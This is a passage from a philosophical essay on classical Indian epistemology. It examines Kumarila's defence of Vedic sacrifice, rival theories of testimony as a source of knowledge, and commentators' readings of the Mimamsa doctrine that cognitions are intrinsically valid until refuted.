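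Kumarila's best answer is that a text which forbids an act and then commands it would be incoherent, so a reader should look for a way to limit one of the two instructions. Vachaspati finds no incoherence. A surgeon might tell a patient that an operation will hurt and also that he should have it. But Vachaspati's reading turns the prohibition into a similar warning, and it is hard to see why anyone should obey it when he thinks the reward is large enough. Mandana avoided this consequence by holding, as the harsher Samkhya view does, that no benefit makes up for the bad karma. But if so, nobody should perform the jyotishtoma.

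### Whether the argument protects too much

To Buddhists and Jains, who did not accept the Veda, Kumarila's defence looked like a way of protecting priests from criticism. If an animal's suffering is no evidence against killing it, then no fact about the victim could count against a sacrifice. An early Samkhya commentary calls the Vedic rites impure because they involve killing animals and, in the purushamedha, human beings. Kumarila's argument would rule out a human victim's pain as evidence of sin, just as it rules out a goat's.

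The Jains said that sacrificers and butchers do the same thing. Akalanka, an eighth-century Jain, remarked that if killing served a religious purpose, it would be best to become a hunter or a fisherman. In the *Yashastilaka*, a tenth-century Jain tale that Handiqui discusses in *Yasastilaka and Indian Culture*, Yashodhara makes a similar remark about butchers and heaven. He adds that men with greedy appetites composed such scriptures to earn a living.

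The comparison with hunters does not address Kumarila's position, because he thinks that hunters break the prohibition and sacrificers do not. As Andrijanić stresses, none of these defences of sacrifice extends to killing animals for other purposes. Yashodhara's remark about greed is more relevant, because it gives a reason to distrust the text that supposedly reveals what is sinful, rather than inferring sin from suffering. To answer it, Kumarila would have to show that the Veda has no author who could have been greedy.

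Kumarila would need to show this anyway, because other people could use his argument. Suppose a sect's scripture commands its members to strangle travellers. They could say that the travellers' pain is no sign that the stranglers will suffer, and that only scripture reveals what is right. Kumarila could not reply that strangling is cruel, only that their scripture is unreliable and his is not. So his argument about pain removes one kind of objection to sacrifice but gives no reason to think that sacrifice is right.

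In *Syadvada Manjari*, the Jain commentator Mallishena disputes the claim that sacrifice is an exception to the rule against harm. According to the verse he explains, an exception must be pertinent to its rule. He presumably means that the exception should serve the same purpose as the rule. The verse also compares the sacrificer to a man who kills his own son to gain a kingdom, since the man has still killed his son even if he becomes king.

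Mallishena's Mimamsa opponent replies that the Jains also make exceptions. The Jains do allow the building of temples, although they believe that particles of earth contain souls and that the builders destroy some of them. In a verse that Thomas translates, a Jain teacher defends this by saying that people whom the temple enlightens will protect such souls, and compares the builder to a physician who cuts a sick man's veins. The comparison is not very good, because the physician cuts the man he is trying to cure, while the souls that die under the temple are not the ones that benefit.

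Andrijanić knows of no Buddhist reply to Kumarila's new Mimamsa arguments. Either nobody wrote one or it has not survived.

### More careful inferences from welfare

A critic of sacrifice can refine the simple rule about pleasure and pain. He might count harm that nobody feels, in which case the student wrongs his teacher even if the teacher never learns of the affair. He might also count an act's usual consequences. Buddhists say that drinking makes people heedless, and heedless people hurt others. With enough such adjustments, a rule about welfare could probably give the accepted verdict on the student and the drinker.

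Another possibility is to judge an act by the agent's motive. A commentary on the Yoga Sutra, the founding text of the Yoga school, divides harm into harm done from anger, from delusion, and from greed, as when someone wants meat or hides. On this view the student is guilty because he acts from lust, however his teacher's wife feels. The sacrificer is not angry with the goat and may not care about the meat, but he fits the commentary's example of delusion, a man who does harm while thinking "merit will be mine". But that thought is a delusion only if sacrifice earns no merit, so the critic has assumed what he set out to prove.

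These rules avoid Kumarila's counterexamples but not his argument about pervasion. Whether the critic's sign is unfelt harm, likely harm or a bad motive, he has no observed case that connects it with what happens to the agent after death. The argument therefore applies to every inference from welfare, and the counterexamples are an additional objection to the crudest one.

However, someone might object to killing the goat without predicting anything about the sacrificer. He could say that the goat's pain is itself a reason not to kill it. He does not use the pain as a sign of something unseen, so he does not need a pervasion between pain and later suffering. Kumarila can answer that dharma, as he uses the word, is a means to the agent's own highest good. This answer is consistent, but it does not refute the objection. It also makes the claim that only the Veda reveals dharma less impressive,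 since a person could then know an important reason for or against an act without knowing anything about dharma.

Some defenders of sacrifice tried to account for the animal's suffering. In *Syadvada Manjari*, the Mimamsaka suggests that Vedic mantras transform killing much as beating iron into a thin leaf makes it float, though a lump of the same iron sinks. Mallishena replies that anyone can see the iron change, but nobody sees the animals stop feeling pain when a priest recites mantras over them. He imagines them calling out for some "compassionate person for refuge".

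Ramanuja, a Vedanta philosopher of the eleventh and twelfth centuries, cited a Vedic passage in which the victim rises to heaven with a golden body, and compared its pain to that of a patient under treatment. Andrijanić notes that the animal's own fate therefore matters in Ramanuja's account, whereas Kumarila and Prabhakara treated the animal only as an accessory to the rite. Ramanuja's defence is kinder than Kumarila's, but it implies that killing the goat would need an excuse if the goat did not benefit. It is also open to the Charvakas' much older question of why a sacrificer doesn't sacrifice his own father if victims go to heaven.

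## How a sentence can be a source of knowledge

Kumarila's arguments against inference would rule out the Veda too if learning from a sentence were a kind of inference. To infer from "one who desires heaven should perform the agnihotra" that the rite leads to heaven, a man would need a pervasion between sentences of that sort and the truth. He has plenty of evidence that honest, well-informed people tell the truth, but that rule does not apply to the Veda if, as the Mimamsakas say, nobody composed it. Testimony therefore has to be a separate source of knowledge. By Dixit's count, nine of the eighteen main sections of the Shlokavarttika deal with questions about it.

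Shabara begins by saying that an injunction can make known what is past, present or future, and what is subtle, hidden or remote, while no sense organ can. Sentences in general can do this. A grandmother can tell a child about a flood that happened before he was born, and a messenger can report a battle on the other side of the mountains.

However, Shabara's observation separates language from perception but not from inference. A man who sees a swollen river can infer that it rained upstream yesterday. Graheli (2017), in *Bhaṭṭa Jayanta*, quotes the Vaisheshika commentator Candrananda, who argues that testimony resembles inference because both give knowledge of the past, the future and things beyond the senses, and both depend on memory. The man remembers what makes rivers rise, and a hearer remembers the convention that gives a word its meaning.

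### The reduction to inference

A traveller comes to a wide river, where a boatman tells him, "There is ripe fruit on the far bank." The traveller can't see the fruit from where he is standing.

For the Vaisheshikas, a listener learns about fruit he does not perceive much as he would learn about a fire from its smoke. He has already learned that the word "fruit" goes with fruit, so he can get from the word he hears to the thing itself. Prashastapada concludes that testimony works in the same way as inference. He applies this to the Veda as well, saying that its authority depends on the authority of its speaker.

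The Buddhists focused on the speaker, in this case the boatman. Later writers attribute to Dignaga the argument that the statements of trustworthy people are alike in not misleading anyone, so a hearer can infer that a particular one is true. Dharmakirti's school added that words are evidence of what the speaker has in mind. *Is there an Irreducible Mode of Word-Generated Knowledge?* (Mohanty 1994) cites a passage from the Buddhist commentator Dharmottara that mentions this view, on which an intention causes the words and is what a hearer learns from them. The boatman's words are not a direct sign of fruit, because he could say the same thing after monkeys had eaten it all.

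Shridhara later joined these ideas together, on a reconstruction by Taber that Graheli discusses. In the traveller's case, the reasoning would be:

1. The boatman has spoken these words, so he has it in mind that there is fruit on the far bank;
2. he is honest and knows the river;
3. what such a man has in mind about the river is true;
4. therefore there is fruit on the far bank.

This is an attractive account of the boatman. It explains why the traveller might hesitate on learning that the boatman charges for the crossing.

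Treating a sentence as a sign of what its composer believed or wanted is much harder for a Mimamsaka to accept in the case of the sentence about the agnihotra. A Buddhist can infer that its composer believed that the rite leads to heaven, or wanted other people to believe it. To infer that the rite does lead to heaven, he would need a composer who knew about heaven, and Kumarila himself denies that any person could. If the sentence had no composer, there is no belief or wish to infer from it.

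### Kumarila on understanding a new sentence

Kumarila was dissatisfied with existing defences of testimony as distinct from inference, including those of the Samkhya school. Defenders of testimony had pointed out that words have their meanings by convention. Kumarila replied that some gestures do too, and that people infer things from gestures. The defenders had also said that a half-understood sentence suggests several meanings. Dixit reports his answer that a half-recognised sign can likewise suggest several things. Hearers also need no example, such as a kitchen where smoke and fire occur together, but this doesn't distinguish testimony from inference either, since people who are used to smoke and fire infer one from the other without thinking of an example.

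In his own argument about single words, Kumarila asks what corresponds to the hill in the inference from smoke to fire. The smoke is on the hill, but the word "fruit" is not on the fruit. As Shabara had remarked, we find the word in the mouth and the thing on the ground. A word and its object need not exist at the same time either. Jayanta, who took over most of Kumarila's arguments here, observes that people still use the name of Yudhishthira, a king in the epic *Mahabharata*, although he is long gone.

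If the Vaisheshika puts the word itself in the place of the hill, the hearer concludes "this word means fruit". But a hearer who can draw that conclusion already understands the word. The Vaisheshika also can't appeal to the *idea* of the word regularly going with the idea of fruit, because this happens only for people who know the language. The regularity results from their understanding and can't explain it.

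The traveller learns nothing about the river from the word "fruit" alone. He needs a sentence. Kumarila argues that people understand a sentence from the meanings of its words, without having experienced a connection between that sentence and the fact it states. Jayanta gives the example of a verse that a poet has just composed. A listener who knows the words understands the verse the first time he hears it, whereas nobody can infer fire from smoke the first time he sees smoke.

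A Vaisheshika might answer that the hill is new as well. The man has never seen smoke on this particular hill, but he has a general rule, and perhaps the listener has general rules for combining words. However, rules for combining "ripe" and "fruit" lead only to the thought of ripe fruit, whether or not there is any, so they are not a pervasion between words and facts. In a verse that Dixit translates, Kumarila says that a word produces understanding "concerning even an altogether absent object".

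He makes a similar distinction against Dignaga's argument. In verses that Jayanta quotes, Kumarila separates the truth of a statement from its meaning. A hearer may infer the truth from the speaker's trustworthiness, but by then he already knows the meaning, and he would have understood a liar just as well. Jayanta uses the same idea against the inference to what the speaker has in mind. When the traveller hears a voice, he can infer that somebody wants to say something, but he can't infer that the boatman has *fruit* in mind until he has understood the word "fruit".

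These arguments seem to show that understanding a sentence is not an inference. But Dharmakirti could accept this and still say that the traveller *knows* there is fruit only by inference. Kumarila even agrees that people infer the truth of human statements from the speaker's character. To make testimony a separate source of knowledge, he has to add that what someone learns by understanding a sentence counts as knowledge unless something defeats it. Asking about the boatman is then a way to remove a doubt. A student who understands the command about the agnihotra has no speaker to ask about, so on Kumarila's view he already knows that the rite leads to heaven.

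### Testimony that depends on a speaker

Nyaya philosophers agreed with Kumarila that testimony is not inference, and with the Buddhists that it needs a reliable speaker. Their founding text defines testimony as the instruction of a trustworthy person. The boatman qualifies if he knows about the fruit and wants to report what he knows truthfully. According to Jayanta, the boatman need not have seen the fruit, since he may have inferred that it is there. He need not be learned or pious either, because Jayanta allows that seers, cultivated people and barbarians can all be trustworthy.

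Jayanta also thinks that words get their meanings by convention, whereas the Mimamsakas thought the connection was eternal. He admits that inference helps people learn a language. A child hears "bring the cow" and "tie up the cow", sees what the adults do each time, and works out which word refers to the animal. But once the child has learned the word, he understands it without inference. The traveller likewise understands the boatman directly, and gains knowledge from what the boatman says if the boatman is trustworthy.

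The same account applies to the agnihotra. Someone who hears the command to perform the rite can know that it leads to heaven because the author of the Veda knew it. This account has the advantage of explaining statements about rivers and statements about heaven with one theory, but it requires an author with knowledge that Kumarila says nobody could have.

Jayanta's position is less clearly different from the Buddhists'. He says that the speaker's trustworthiness proves that a hearer's cognition is valid but does not produce the cognition. According to Graheli, he also holds that cognitions about things nobody can perceive must be validated by something outside them. A careful follower of Jayanta would therefore reason from the author's trustworthiness to the truth of the statement before relying on the command about the agnihotra, which is close to what Dignaga recommended. Jayanta and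 Dignaga still disagree about whether to call the hearer's first cognition testimony or merely an impression.

### Prabhakara's division

Prabhakara agreed with the Buddhists that human speech gives knowledge through inference. On his account, the traveller infers from the boatman's words what the boatman thinks, and then, if the boatman is reliable, that there is fruit. For him, only the Veda is testimony in the strict sense. It has no speaker whose thoughts a hearer could infer, so its words by themselves make the obligation to sacrifice known.

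This explains why people ask who told them about the fruit, while in the Mimamsa view that question doesn't arise for the agnihotra. It also fits Prabhakara's view that no other source could reveal a commandment. Dixit describes a similar, earlier proposal that Kumarila considered, in which some Mimamsakas said that testimony differs from the other means of knowledge by having its own subject matter. Kumarila agreed that this was true of the Veda but objected that it left out human speech, which he would not treat as inference because he thought there was something distinctive about it too.

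A listener understands a poet's new verse in the same way that a student understands a Vedic sentence that is new to him, and both must understand the words before they can think about anybody's intentions. Prabhakara's followers can reply that the words have the same power in both cases, but that with a human speaker the possibility of error holds the hearer back until he has made his inference. This reply is sensible, but it places the difference in the hearer's reasons for doubt rather than in how the words work, and Kumarila could agree with most of it.

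Prabhakara's division also makes it harder to persuade a Buddhist that testimony is a separate source of knowledge. Kumarila can start with the sentences of boatmen and poets, which everybody understands, and argue from there to the Veda. Prabhakara has already conceded every case the Buddhist recognises, so his only remaining example is the Veda, which is the case in dispute.

### Understanding and knowing

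*Philosophy and Vedic Exegesis in the Mimamsa* translates a passage in which Shabara argues that it is contradictory to say that the Vedic word "states" something and does so "incorrectly". If "states" means "makes known", he is right, because nobody can come to know something false. But if it only means "gives the hearer an idea", there is no contradiction, since the boatman can give the traveller a clear idea of fruit that isn't there.

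J. N. Mohanty, a modern philosopher who wrote on Indian theories of knowledge, turned this difference into an objection to the whole doctrine in his foreword to Purushottama Bilimoria's *Śabdapramāṇa*, a study of testimony. Suppose somebody says that there is a jar on the floor when there is none. The hearer understands the sentence and may think he knows where the jar is. When he finds out that there is no jar, he gives up the claim to know but still understands what he heard, so knowledge must require more than understanding.

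Mohanty thinks that Indian theories generally did not allow that a false sentence can be understood. They held that words refer directly to things, and that a sentence refers to a complex of related things, such as a jar on a floor. Understanding the sentence means knowing that complex. If there is no jar on the floor, there is nothing to know and so, strictly speaking, nothing to understand. Arindam Chakrabarti defended a version of this view, in which a false sentence only makes the hearer remember jars and floors, without combining them into a single thought.

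Mohanty replies that a man who believes a false sentence can't tell his state of mind from that of a man who believes a true one. He adds that people sometimes hear a true sentence and take it to be false. If the boatman is telling the truth but the traveller thinks he is lying, the traveller has surely understood him but doesn't know that there is fruit. Chakrabarti's proposal also has the strange result that whether the traveller has understood the boatman depends on whether monkeys had been to the far bank that morning.

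This applies less to Kumarila than to the theorists Mohanty has in mind. Kumarila says that words produce understanding of things that do not exist, and that a hearer knows what a statement means before he knows whether it is true. Jayanta's position is less clear. Taber thought that Jayanta too distinguished grasping a sentence's meaning from grasping its truth, but Graheli sides with Chakrabarti and B. K. Matilal, who deny that the early Nyaya school recognised any neutral kind of understanding. Jayanta does say that a sentence gives its hearer a definite cognition and not a mere impression.

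But the Veda still poses a problem for Kumarila. A Buddhist who knows Sanskrit understands the command about the agnihotra as well as any Mimamsaka does, but doesn't believe that the rite leads to heaven. Understanding the command therefore can't be the same as knowing that the rite has this result. Kumarila has to say that the Buddhist has been given the knowledge and has rejected it without good reason.

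Bilimoria replies that Mohanty has misread the doctrine by bringing in the logician Gottlob Frege's ideas about language. Frege distinguished the sense of an expression from what it refers to, so on his view one can grasp the sense of a sentence without knowing whether it is true. Bilimoria draws instead on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation who held that understanding and language belong together. Applied to testimony, this suggests that people grow up within a language and a tradition and normally take in what they hear as information about the world, rather than first receiving a neutral meaning and then looking for evidence.

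This is quite convincing as a description of ordinary life, where a traveller who asks for directions usually just follows them. But it doesn't answer Mohanty's cases, which require only that people *can* understand a sentence without knowing it to be true. The traveller understood a boatman he disbelieved, and we can see this without relying on Frege. The appeal to tradition also supports other traditions equally, since Buddhists grew up taking in the words of the Buddha.

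Dharmaraja, whose seventeenth-century Vedanta manual is the starting point of Bilimoria's book, gives a more promising answer. He says that a sentence is a means of knowledge if no other means of knowledge contradicts the connection it is meant to convey. This supplies the extra condition that Mohanty asked for, but the condition is ambiguous. If it means that nothing has contradicted the sentence so far, then the traveller knows there is fruit until he crosses the river and finds none, which can't be right. If it means that nothing ever could contradict the sentence, he may well know there is fruit, but he can't tell that he knows it merely from understanding the boatman.

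### Whether a command gives anyone something to know

Mohanty also doubted that injunctions give knowledge of facts. The boatman's sentence is true or false, depending on what is on the far bank. Like "Shut the door!", the command "Perform the agnihotra!" is neither true nor false. A student can know that the Veda contains the command, and he may come to believe that he ought to obey it, but it isn't obvious what fact he has learned from it.

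The Mimamsakas encouraged this objection to some extent by treating sacred texts as authoritative only about what ought to be, not about what is, as Elisa Freschi explains in an interview, 3:16's *The Prābhākara Mīmāṃsā School*. But the distinction also helped them. *The Mīmāṃsā approach to the sentence meaning as something to be done* (2017) explains that they held perception and inference to convey only what exists. Nothing that people see or infer can therefore contradict a sentence about what they should do.

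Mandana has the easiest answer to Mohanty, because he reads the command as a true-or-false statement about how to reach heaven. Kumarila can say something similar. But this kind of answer gives up some of the command's protection from counterevidence, since someone might in principle find evidence against a statement about cause and effect. The Mimamsakas could reply only that nobody is in a position to find such evidence.

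For Prabhakara, the Veda's teaching is still protected from refutation by observation, because the student learns that he is under an obligation, and no observation of sacrificers or their fortunes could show that he isn't. Unlike a bare order, "You ought to sacrifice" can also be true or false, so there is something for the student to know. The difficulty is that no observation could count against a mistaken sense of obligation either.

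## Whether knowledge is valid until refuted

Kumarila held that a student who understands the command about the agnihotra needs no further support for it. Shabara had similarly held that if a Vedic sentence gives its hearer a definite idea, the hearer may act on it until somebody shows that it is false, for example by producing a man who performed the agnihotra and did not reach heaven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that most people would reply that the burden of proof is on Shabara. Kumarila responded by setting the Veda aside for a while and asking how anybody knows anything.

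### The regress of confirmation

In verse 47 of the codana chapter, Kumarila says that all means of knowledge are intrinsically valid, because "a capacity not already existing by itself cannot be produced by anything else". If a woman's seeing a jar counted as knowledge only once a second cognition had certified it, such as the cognition that her eyes are healthy, the second would need a third, the third would need a fourth, and she would never know about the jar. If one of the later cognitions can be valid without certification, Kumarila asks why the first could not. His commentators add that if people had to wait for confirmation before trusting their cognitions, the whole world would be blind.

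This is a good argument against anyone who says that every cognition needs confirmation, but it does not show that none does. An opponent could trust the sight of a jar at arm's length and still want confirmation of a voice heard in the dark. Kumarila would ask what the difference is. That is a fair question about two glances at a jar, but it is less obviously fair when one cognition is about a jar and the other is about heaven.

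Verse 53 explains how a cognition loses its validity. In McCrea's translation in *Justification, Credibility and Truth* (2018), a cognition is valid "simply by virtue of the fact that it is an awareness" until the person discovers either that the object is different or that the cognition had a faulty cause. Keating, in *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing*, accordingly distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A direct defeater contradicts the first cognition, as when a man who thinks he sees silver looks again and sees mother-of-pearl. An indirect defeater works through inference, as when a man sees a yellow shell and then learns that he has an eye disease. The diagnosis is not about the shell, but he works out from it that the disease explains the yellow.

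Doubts are an exception to the doctrine, because someone who wonders whether a distant shape is a post or a person has no definite cognition that could be valid. But Kumarila says in verse 60 that people who do have a definite cognition should not suspect a fault without evidence of one. A defeater can turn out to be mistaken. If the doctor had confused two patients, the man who saw the yellow shell could go back to his first opinion. Kumarila says that people stop looking after three or four cognitions, which McCrea takes as a rule of thumb.

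It is not obvious that the later of two conflicting cognitions should win, since the man with the shell could decide that his second look was the deceptive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Kumarila's behalf that a later cognition defeats an earlier one only if it strikes the person as correcting what he thought before, as a closer look usually does. This gives less guidance when two people tell him different things, since he may not see either statement as a correction of the other.

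### Three commentators on a piece of false silver

Verse 53 seems to imply that a man who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver has knowledge until he discovers his mistake. The three surviving commentaries on the passage deal with this consequence differently. Parthasarathi sorted out the disagreement by asking whether validity comes from the cognition itself or from its causes, whether it really arises or only appears to, and what validity consists in.

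| Commentator | Where validity comes from | Arises or appears | What it consists in | The false silver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umveka | the causes of the cognition | arises | matching the object | never valid |
| Sucarita | the cognition itself | arises | producing a definite judgement | valid until the man finds out |
| Parthasarathi | the cognition itself | appears | matching the object | only appears valid |

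Umveka held that the causes of a cognition also make it true, unless some fault interferes. Healthy eyes and a piece of silver produce a true cognition of silver without further help, while a false one requires something extra, such as a disease. He took validity to be agreement with the facts, so he held that smoke is valid in relation to fire even when it makes nobody aware of anything.

On this reading no mistake ever counts as knowledge, but the reading fits Kumarila's text badly. Parthasarathi pointed out that in verse 53 cognitions lose their validity, and a later discovery can't make a true cognition false. The regress argument would also fail, because even if the woman's eyes must be healthy for her to see the jar correctly, a regress follows only if she must also know that they are.

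John Taber and Dan Arnold, two modern interpreters who prefer Parthasarathi, add that on Umveka's reading a person could recognise a valid cognition only by examining its causes, the outside check that Kumarila wanted to avoid. McCrea shows that Umveka rejected this view. In his comment on verse 60, Umveka says that a rational person with a definite cognition and no defeater should not suspect an error merely because people have been wrong in other cases. So he accepts the same practical rule as Parthasarathi, though he finds it in a different verse.

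Parthasarathi holds that every definite cognition, true or false, entitles a person to rely on it for the time being. The man who saw false silver was wrong from the start, but he was entitled to believe in it until he looked again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore says that validity, for Parthasarathi, is a matter of justification and not of truth. McCrea objects that Parthasarathi defines validity in a verse as the object's matching the cognition, so Parthasarathi must mean that every cognition *appears* true. The two readings disagree about what "validity" means, but Keating seems right that this makes little difference to what anyone is entitled to believe. On either reading, someone who mistakes a lumpy pillow for a cat is entitled to believe there is a cat on the sofa until he gets closer.

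This reading suits the purpose of the chapter. A Mimamsaka has to begin with all definite cognitions, including those that come from the Veda. He can't begin by asking what makes the recognised means of knowledge valid, because his opponents deny that the Veda is one of them. The reading also answers Dixit's complaint that a cognition nobody has proved invalid might still not be valid. If "valid" means true, Dixit is correct. Parthasarathi could agree and say that the student is still entitled to believe the command.

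But then the student is only entitled to his belief, and he wants to get to heaven. Taber suggests that if a cognition goes unrefuted over the long run, one may suppose that it is really true. This is reasonable when someone mistakes a shell for silver, because he will eventually try to spend it and learn of his mistake. But the inference relies on false beliefs tending to be discovered, and the living do not tend to discover that a belief about heaven is false.

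Sucarita accepts a consequence that worried the others, that a false cognition is valid until it is refuted. He observes that a man who mistakes something else for silver goes after it just as eagerly as a man who sees real silver, which he would not do if he were in doubt. Both men have made a definite judgement, and Sucarita says that validity is nothing more than that. The mistaken man's cognition is therefore valid until he discovers his mistake, and could become valid again if that discovery proved mistaken.

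McCrea thinks this is the closest of the three to what Kumarila wrote, because it gives "validity" the same meaning throughout. He compares it to Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which scientists replace one theory with another for good reasons without getting nearer to a final truth. It is an odd doctrine for a defender of scripture, because the command about the agnihotra would be valid in the same sense that the false silver was valid before anyone looked closely.

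Bandurin (2025), in *Pārthasārathi Contra Sucarita*, objects with the case of a mental patient who believes he is Napoleon. Because the patient's conviction is definite, Sucarita must call it valid. The doctors have evidence against it, but the patient remains as convinced as they are. If neither conviction can match or fail to match the facts, it is hard to say what is wrong with the patient's. Sucarita could say that the belief is invalid for the doctors and valid for the patient. But the same answer, applied to a dispute between a Mimamsaka and a Buddhist, would mean that the agnihotra leads to heaven only for people who think it does, and neither of them would accept that.

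Perhaps no reading fits everything. Keating mentions that Kataoka thinks Kumarila's discussion is inconsistent.

### Successful action and sound sources

Kumarila's opponents held that validity has to come from outside the cognition. According to Shida, the Nyaya school developed its version of this view mainly in comments on the opening words of Vatsyayana's commentary, and Uddyotakara discussed the question before Kumarila did, though less systematically. Keith describes the Nyaya view that a cognition gets its authority from the soundness of its cause, not from itself. On this theory, dreams are not knowledge because nothing sound produces them, but waking cognitions can be knowledge if their source is good.

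The other outside test is successful action. Parthasarathi presents the argument for it as Buddhist. People sometimes have a cognition of a jar when there is no jar, so the cognition alone does not settle whether one is there. A person has to find out whether a real jar caused the cognition, and she knows that one did once she has used the jar to carry water.

Kumarila replies that her awareness of carrying water is just another cognition, which she might also be dreaming. If the Buddhist trusts it without a further check, he should trust her first sight of the jar in the same way. Kumarila allows that using the jar could show her she was wrong, if the water ran straight through it. But he does not think that using it successfully makes her first cognition more valid, and according to McCrea he explicitly attacks the idea that later cognitions add validity to an earlier one by agreeing with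 it.

Acting successfully on a belief seems to strengthen one's claim to knowledge. A woman who has used the same jar every morning for a year surely has a better claim to know about it than someone who has only glimpsed it through a doorway. Kumarila could reply that her belief has had many chances to be refuted and has survived them. But he would then be conceding that surviving tests strengthens a belief's claim to be knowledge, and the belief that the agnihotra leads to heaven has never been tested.

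*Knowledge and Independent Checks in Mīmāṃsā* (Nilanjan Das, 2022) reconstructs another Mimamsaka argument, which relies on a principle connecting knowledge with action. As Bandurin explains the principle, a person can rationally act on an appearance only if he already takes it to be knowledge. The woman who fetches water to confirm that there is a jar must already think she knows there is one, so the later confirmation cannot be what entitles her to act.

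A Naiyayika, a follower of Nyaya, could answer that people often act on less than knowledge. Someone who isn't sure whether a jar is empty can tip it to find out. This works when the action takes little effort, but a sacrifice costs a great deal in priests' fees and animals, so the sacrificer would like to know beforehand that it works. The argument from action is therefore strongest for expensive rites, but these are also the rites for which a sensible person would most want an independent check.

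Testing a cognition by the soundness of its source also leads to the regress if the woman must know that her eyes are sound before she can trust them. The Naiyayika can avoid this by requiring only that her eyes *be* sound. His view then resembles Umveka's, and the woman can know about the jar without having thought about her eyes. But this gives her no way to tell whether she knows, which is the question in disputes about scripture.

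Kumarila allows a cognition to be checked once there is a reason to doubt it. Daniel Immerman has argued that, on Kumarila's doctrine, anyone who knows something can thereby know that he knows it. Keating disagrees. For Kumarila, a cognition reveals its object but never itself, so a person learns that he has had a cognition only by further reasoning, of the same kind that concludes from Devadatta's absence from his house that he is somewhere else. Nobody needs to do this in ordinary life. If the agnihotra does lead to heaven, the student knows this without having considered whether he knows it.

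Suppose a Buddhist argues that someone who believes the Veda does not know what it teaches. Keating treats this as a real reason for doubt, and Kumarila says elsewhere in the chapter that doubtful testimony cannot be a means of knowledge. Presuming that knowledge is valid until refuted therefore does not protect the Veda for long when Buddhists dispute it. The Mimamsaka has to argue that neither kind of defeater could ever arise, because nobody can observe anything that contradicts the Veda's promises and the text has no author whose faults might have corrupted it.

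### Rites for cattle and for a son

The Veda promises some results that anyone can observe, such as cattle from the Chitra rite and the birth of a son from the Putreshti. According to Shah's *Indian Logic Part 03*, the opponent whom Jayanta answers says that men often perform the Chitra and get no cattle, and that a man who does get some may have received them as payment for a service. The opponent adds that the rite for a son often fails too.

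These failures look like direct defeaters. According to the Veda, the Chitra brings cattle, but a man performs it and gets none. The failures also threaten the promise that the agnihotra leads to heaven, so a Mimamsaka can't simply give up the Chitra. If the sentence about cattle is false, the Veda is a source that is sometimes wrong, and a fault in the source is the other kind of defeater.

Jayanta's main reply is that the priests or the sacrificer must have made a mistake. He asks why anyone should suppose the injunction false when a mistake in the performance would explain the failure equally well. Shah thinks Jayanta knew this reply was weak and offered it without much confidence. The rules of ritual do give it some support, because they require a man to perform an elective rite exactly as prescribed. Such rites are complicated, and if getting a detail wrong spoils them, one would expect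 many to fail.

The difficulty is identifying the mistake. If other priests saw the wrong offering go into the fire during the Chitra, they would have evidence of an error apart from the missing cattle. If they saw nothing wrong and inferred an error from the lack of cattle, "every correct performance brings cattle" would be safe from refutation only because nobody would call a performance correct unless cattle followed. Mandana's rule that it rains after every successful performance of the Kariri has the same weakness, unless people can tell that a performance was successful before they know whether it rained.

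Jayanta's second reply answers the opponent's complaint that the result does not follow at once. A rite for a son could not produce one the same day. Jayanta says that the injunction is vindicated if the result appears at any time afterwards, and adds that some rites do work immediately. The Mimamsakas explain the delay by apurva, the unseen effect of a finished rite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard not to regard apurva as an ad hoc device. It certainly looks most ad hoc here, since a man who buys cows eleven years after his Chitra rite can credit the rite even if he would have bought them anyway.

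Either explanation alone would leave room for refutation. If mistakes were the only excuse, a Chitra performed under expert supervision and followed by no cattle would count against the Veda. If delay were the only excuse, a man who performed the rite and died without a cow would count against it. But a believer in rebirth can say that the result will come in another life, or that the rite contained an unnoticed mistake. With all these explanations available, no individual failure could refute the injunction.

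A large number of failures might still be awkward for the Mimamsakas. Suppose a king's officials compared a thousand men who had performed the Chitra with a thousand similar men who had not, and found that the two groups acquired the same number of cattle over their lifetimes. The Mimamsakas could say that most of the rites contained errors or would produce cattle in a later life. But they would then no longer be promising that a man who performs the Chitra can expect cattle in this life, which is when a farmer wants them.

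Failures are more of a problem for Jayanta than for Kumarila. Jayanta thinks that validity comes from outside, so he needs evidence of success, and it matters to him whether the cattle came from the rite or from an employer. Kumarila needs only to show that no failure is conclusive. But the same defence could protect a false claim. Suppose a pedlar sells an ointment for baldness and tells customers who are still bald that they rubbed it in wrongly or should wait for their next life. No result could prove him wrong. Kumarila would say that the pedlar is a human being with a motive for lying, and that repeated failures are a good reason to suspect him. With the Veda, he thinks, there is nobody to suspect, so only the performance can be at fault.

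### A rival scripture

A sect's scripture might say that anyone who desires heaven must never offer anything into a fire, and that people who perform the agnihotra go to hell. The sentence is clear, so a member of the sect who hears it has a definite cognition. He cannot check it by observation, just as a Mimamsaka cannot check the command to perform the agnihotra. Under verse 53, his cognition is valid unless he meets a defeater. On Parthasarathi's reading, he is entitled to believe it and the Mimamsaka is entitled to believe the opposite, though at least one of them must be wrong.

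Now suppose a man from neither group hears both sentences. They contradict each other, but neither strikes him as a correction of the other, so he is left in doubt, like someone who can't tell a post from a person. Kumarila says that a doubtful cognition has no validity. The doctrine therefore supports each scripture only among people who haven't heard the other.

Intrinsic validity by itself cannot single out the Veda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the American philosopher William Alston used a very similar theory to defend belief in God on the basis of religious experience. Arnold likewise sees an affinity between Mimamsa and "reformed epistemology", a movement in the philosophy of religion to which Alston belonged and which holds that belief in God can be rational without proof. Kumarila denied that a god composed the Veda, so a theory that supports his position and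 Alston's equally well cannot decide between them.

The Veda's promises cannot be refuted, but this is no reason to believe them. A text claiming that Jaimini had an even number of hairs on his head could not be refuted either, because the evidence is lost, and that loss gives nobody a reason to think the number was even.

Kumarila would therefore have to find a defeater that applies to the sect's scripture and not to the Veda. The obvious one is that the sect's scripture was composed by a human being, and human beings lie and make mistakes. But according to verse 60, nobody should suspect a fault without evidence of one. A sectarian could reply that the possibility of his teacher's having erred is no evidence that he did, just as the existence of eye disease is no evidence that a particular man has it.

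Kumarila argues more specifically that if no human being could know what leads to heaven, a teacher who made claims about it must have been guessing, lying or repeating what somebody else had told him. That would be the evidence of a fault that verse 60 requires. But his attack on omniscience did not prove that such knowledge is impossible. Objecting that nobody has shown the teacher's source to be sound would demand the kind of proof that Kumarila's doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary.

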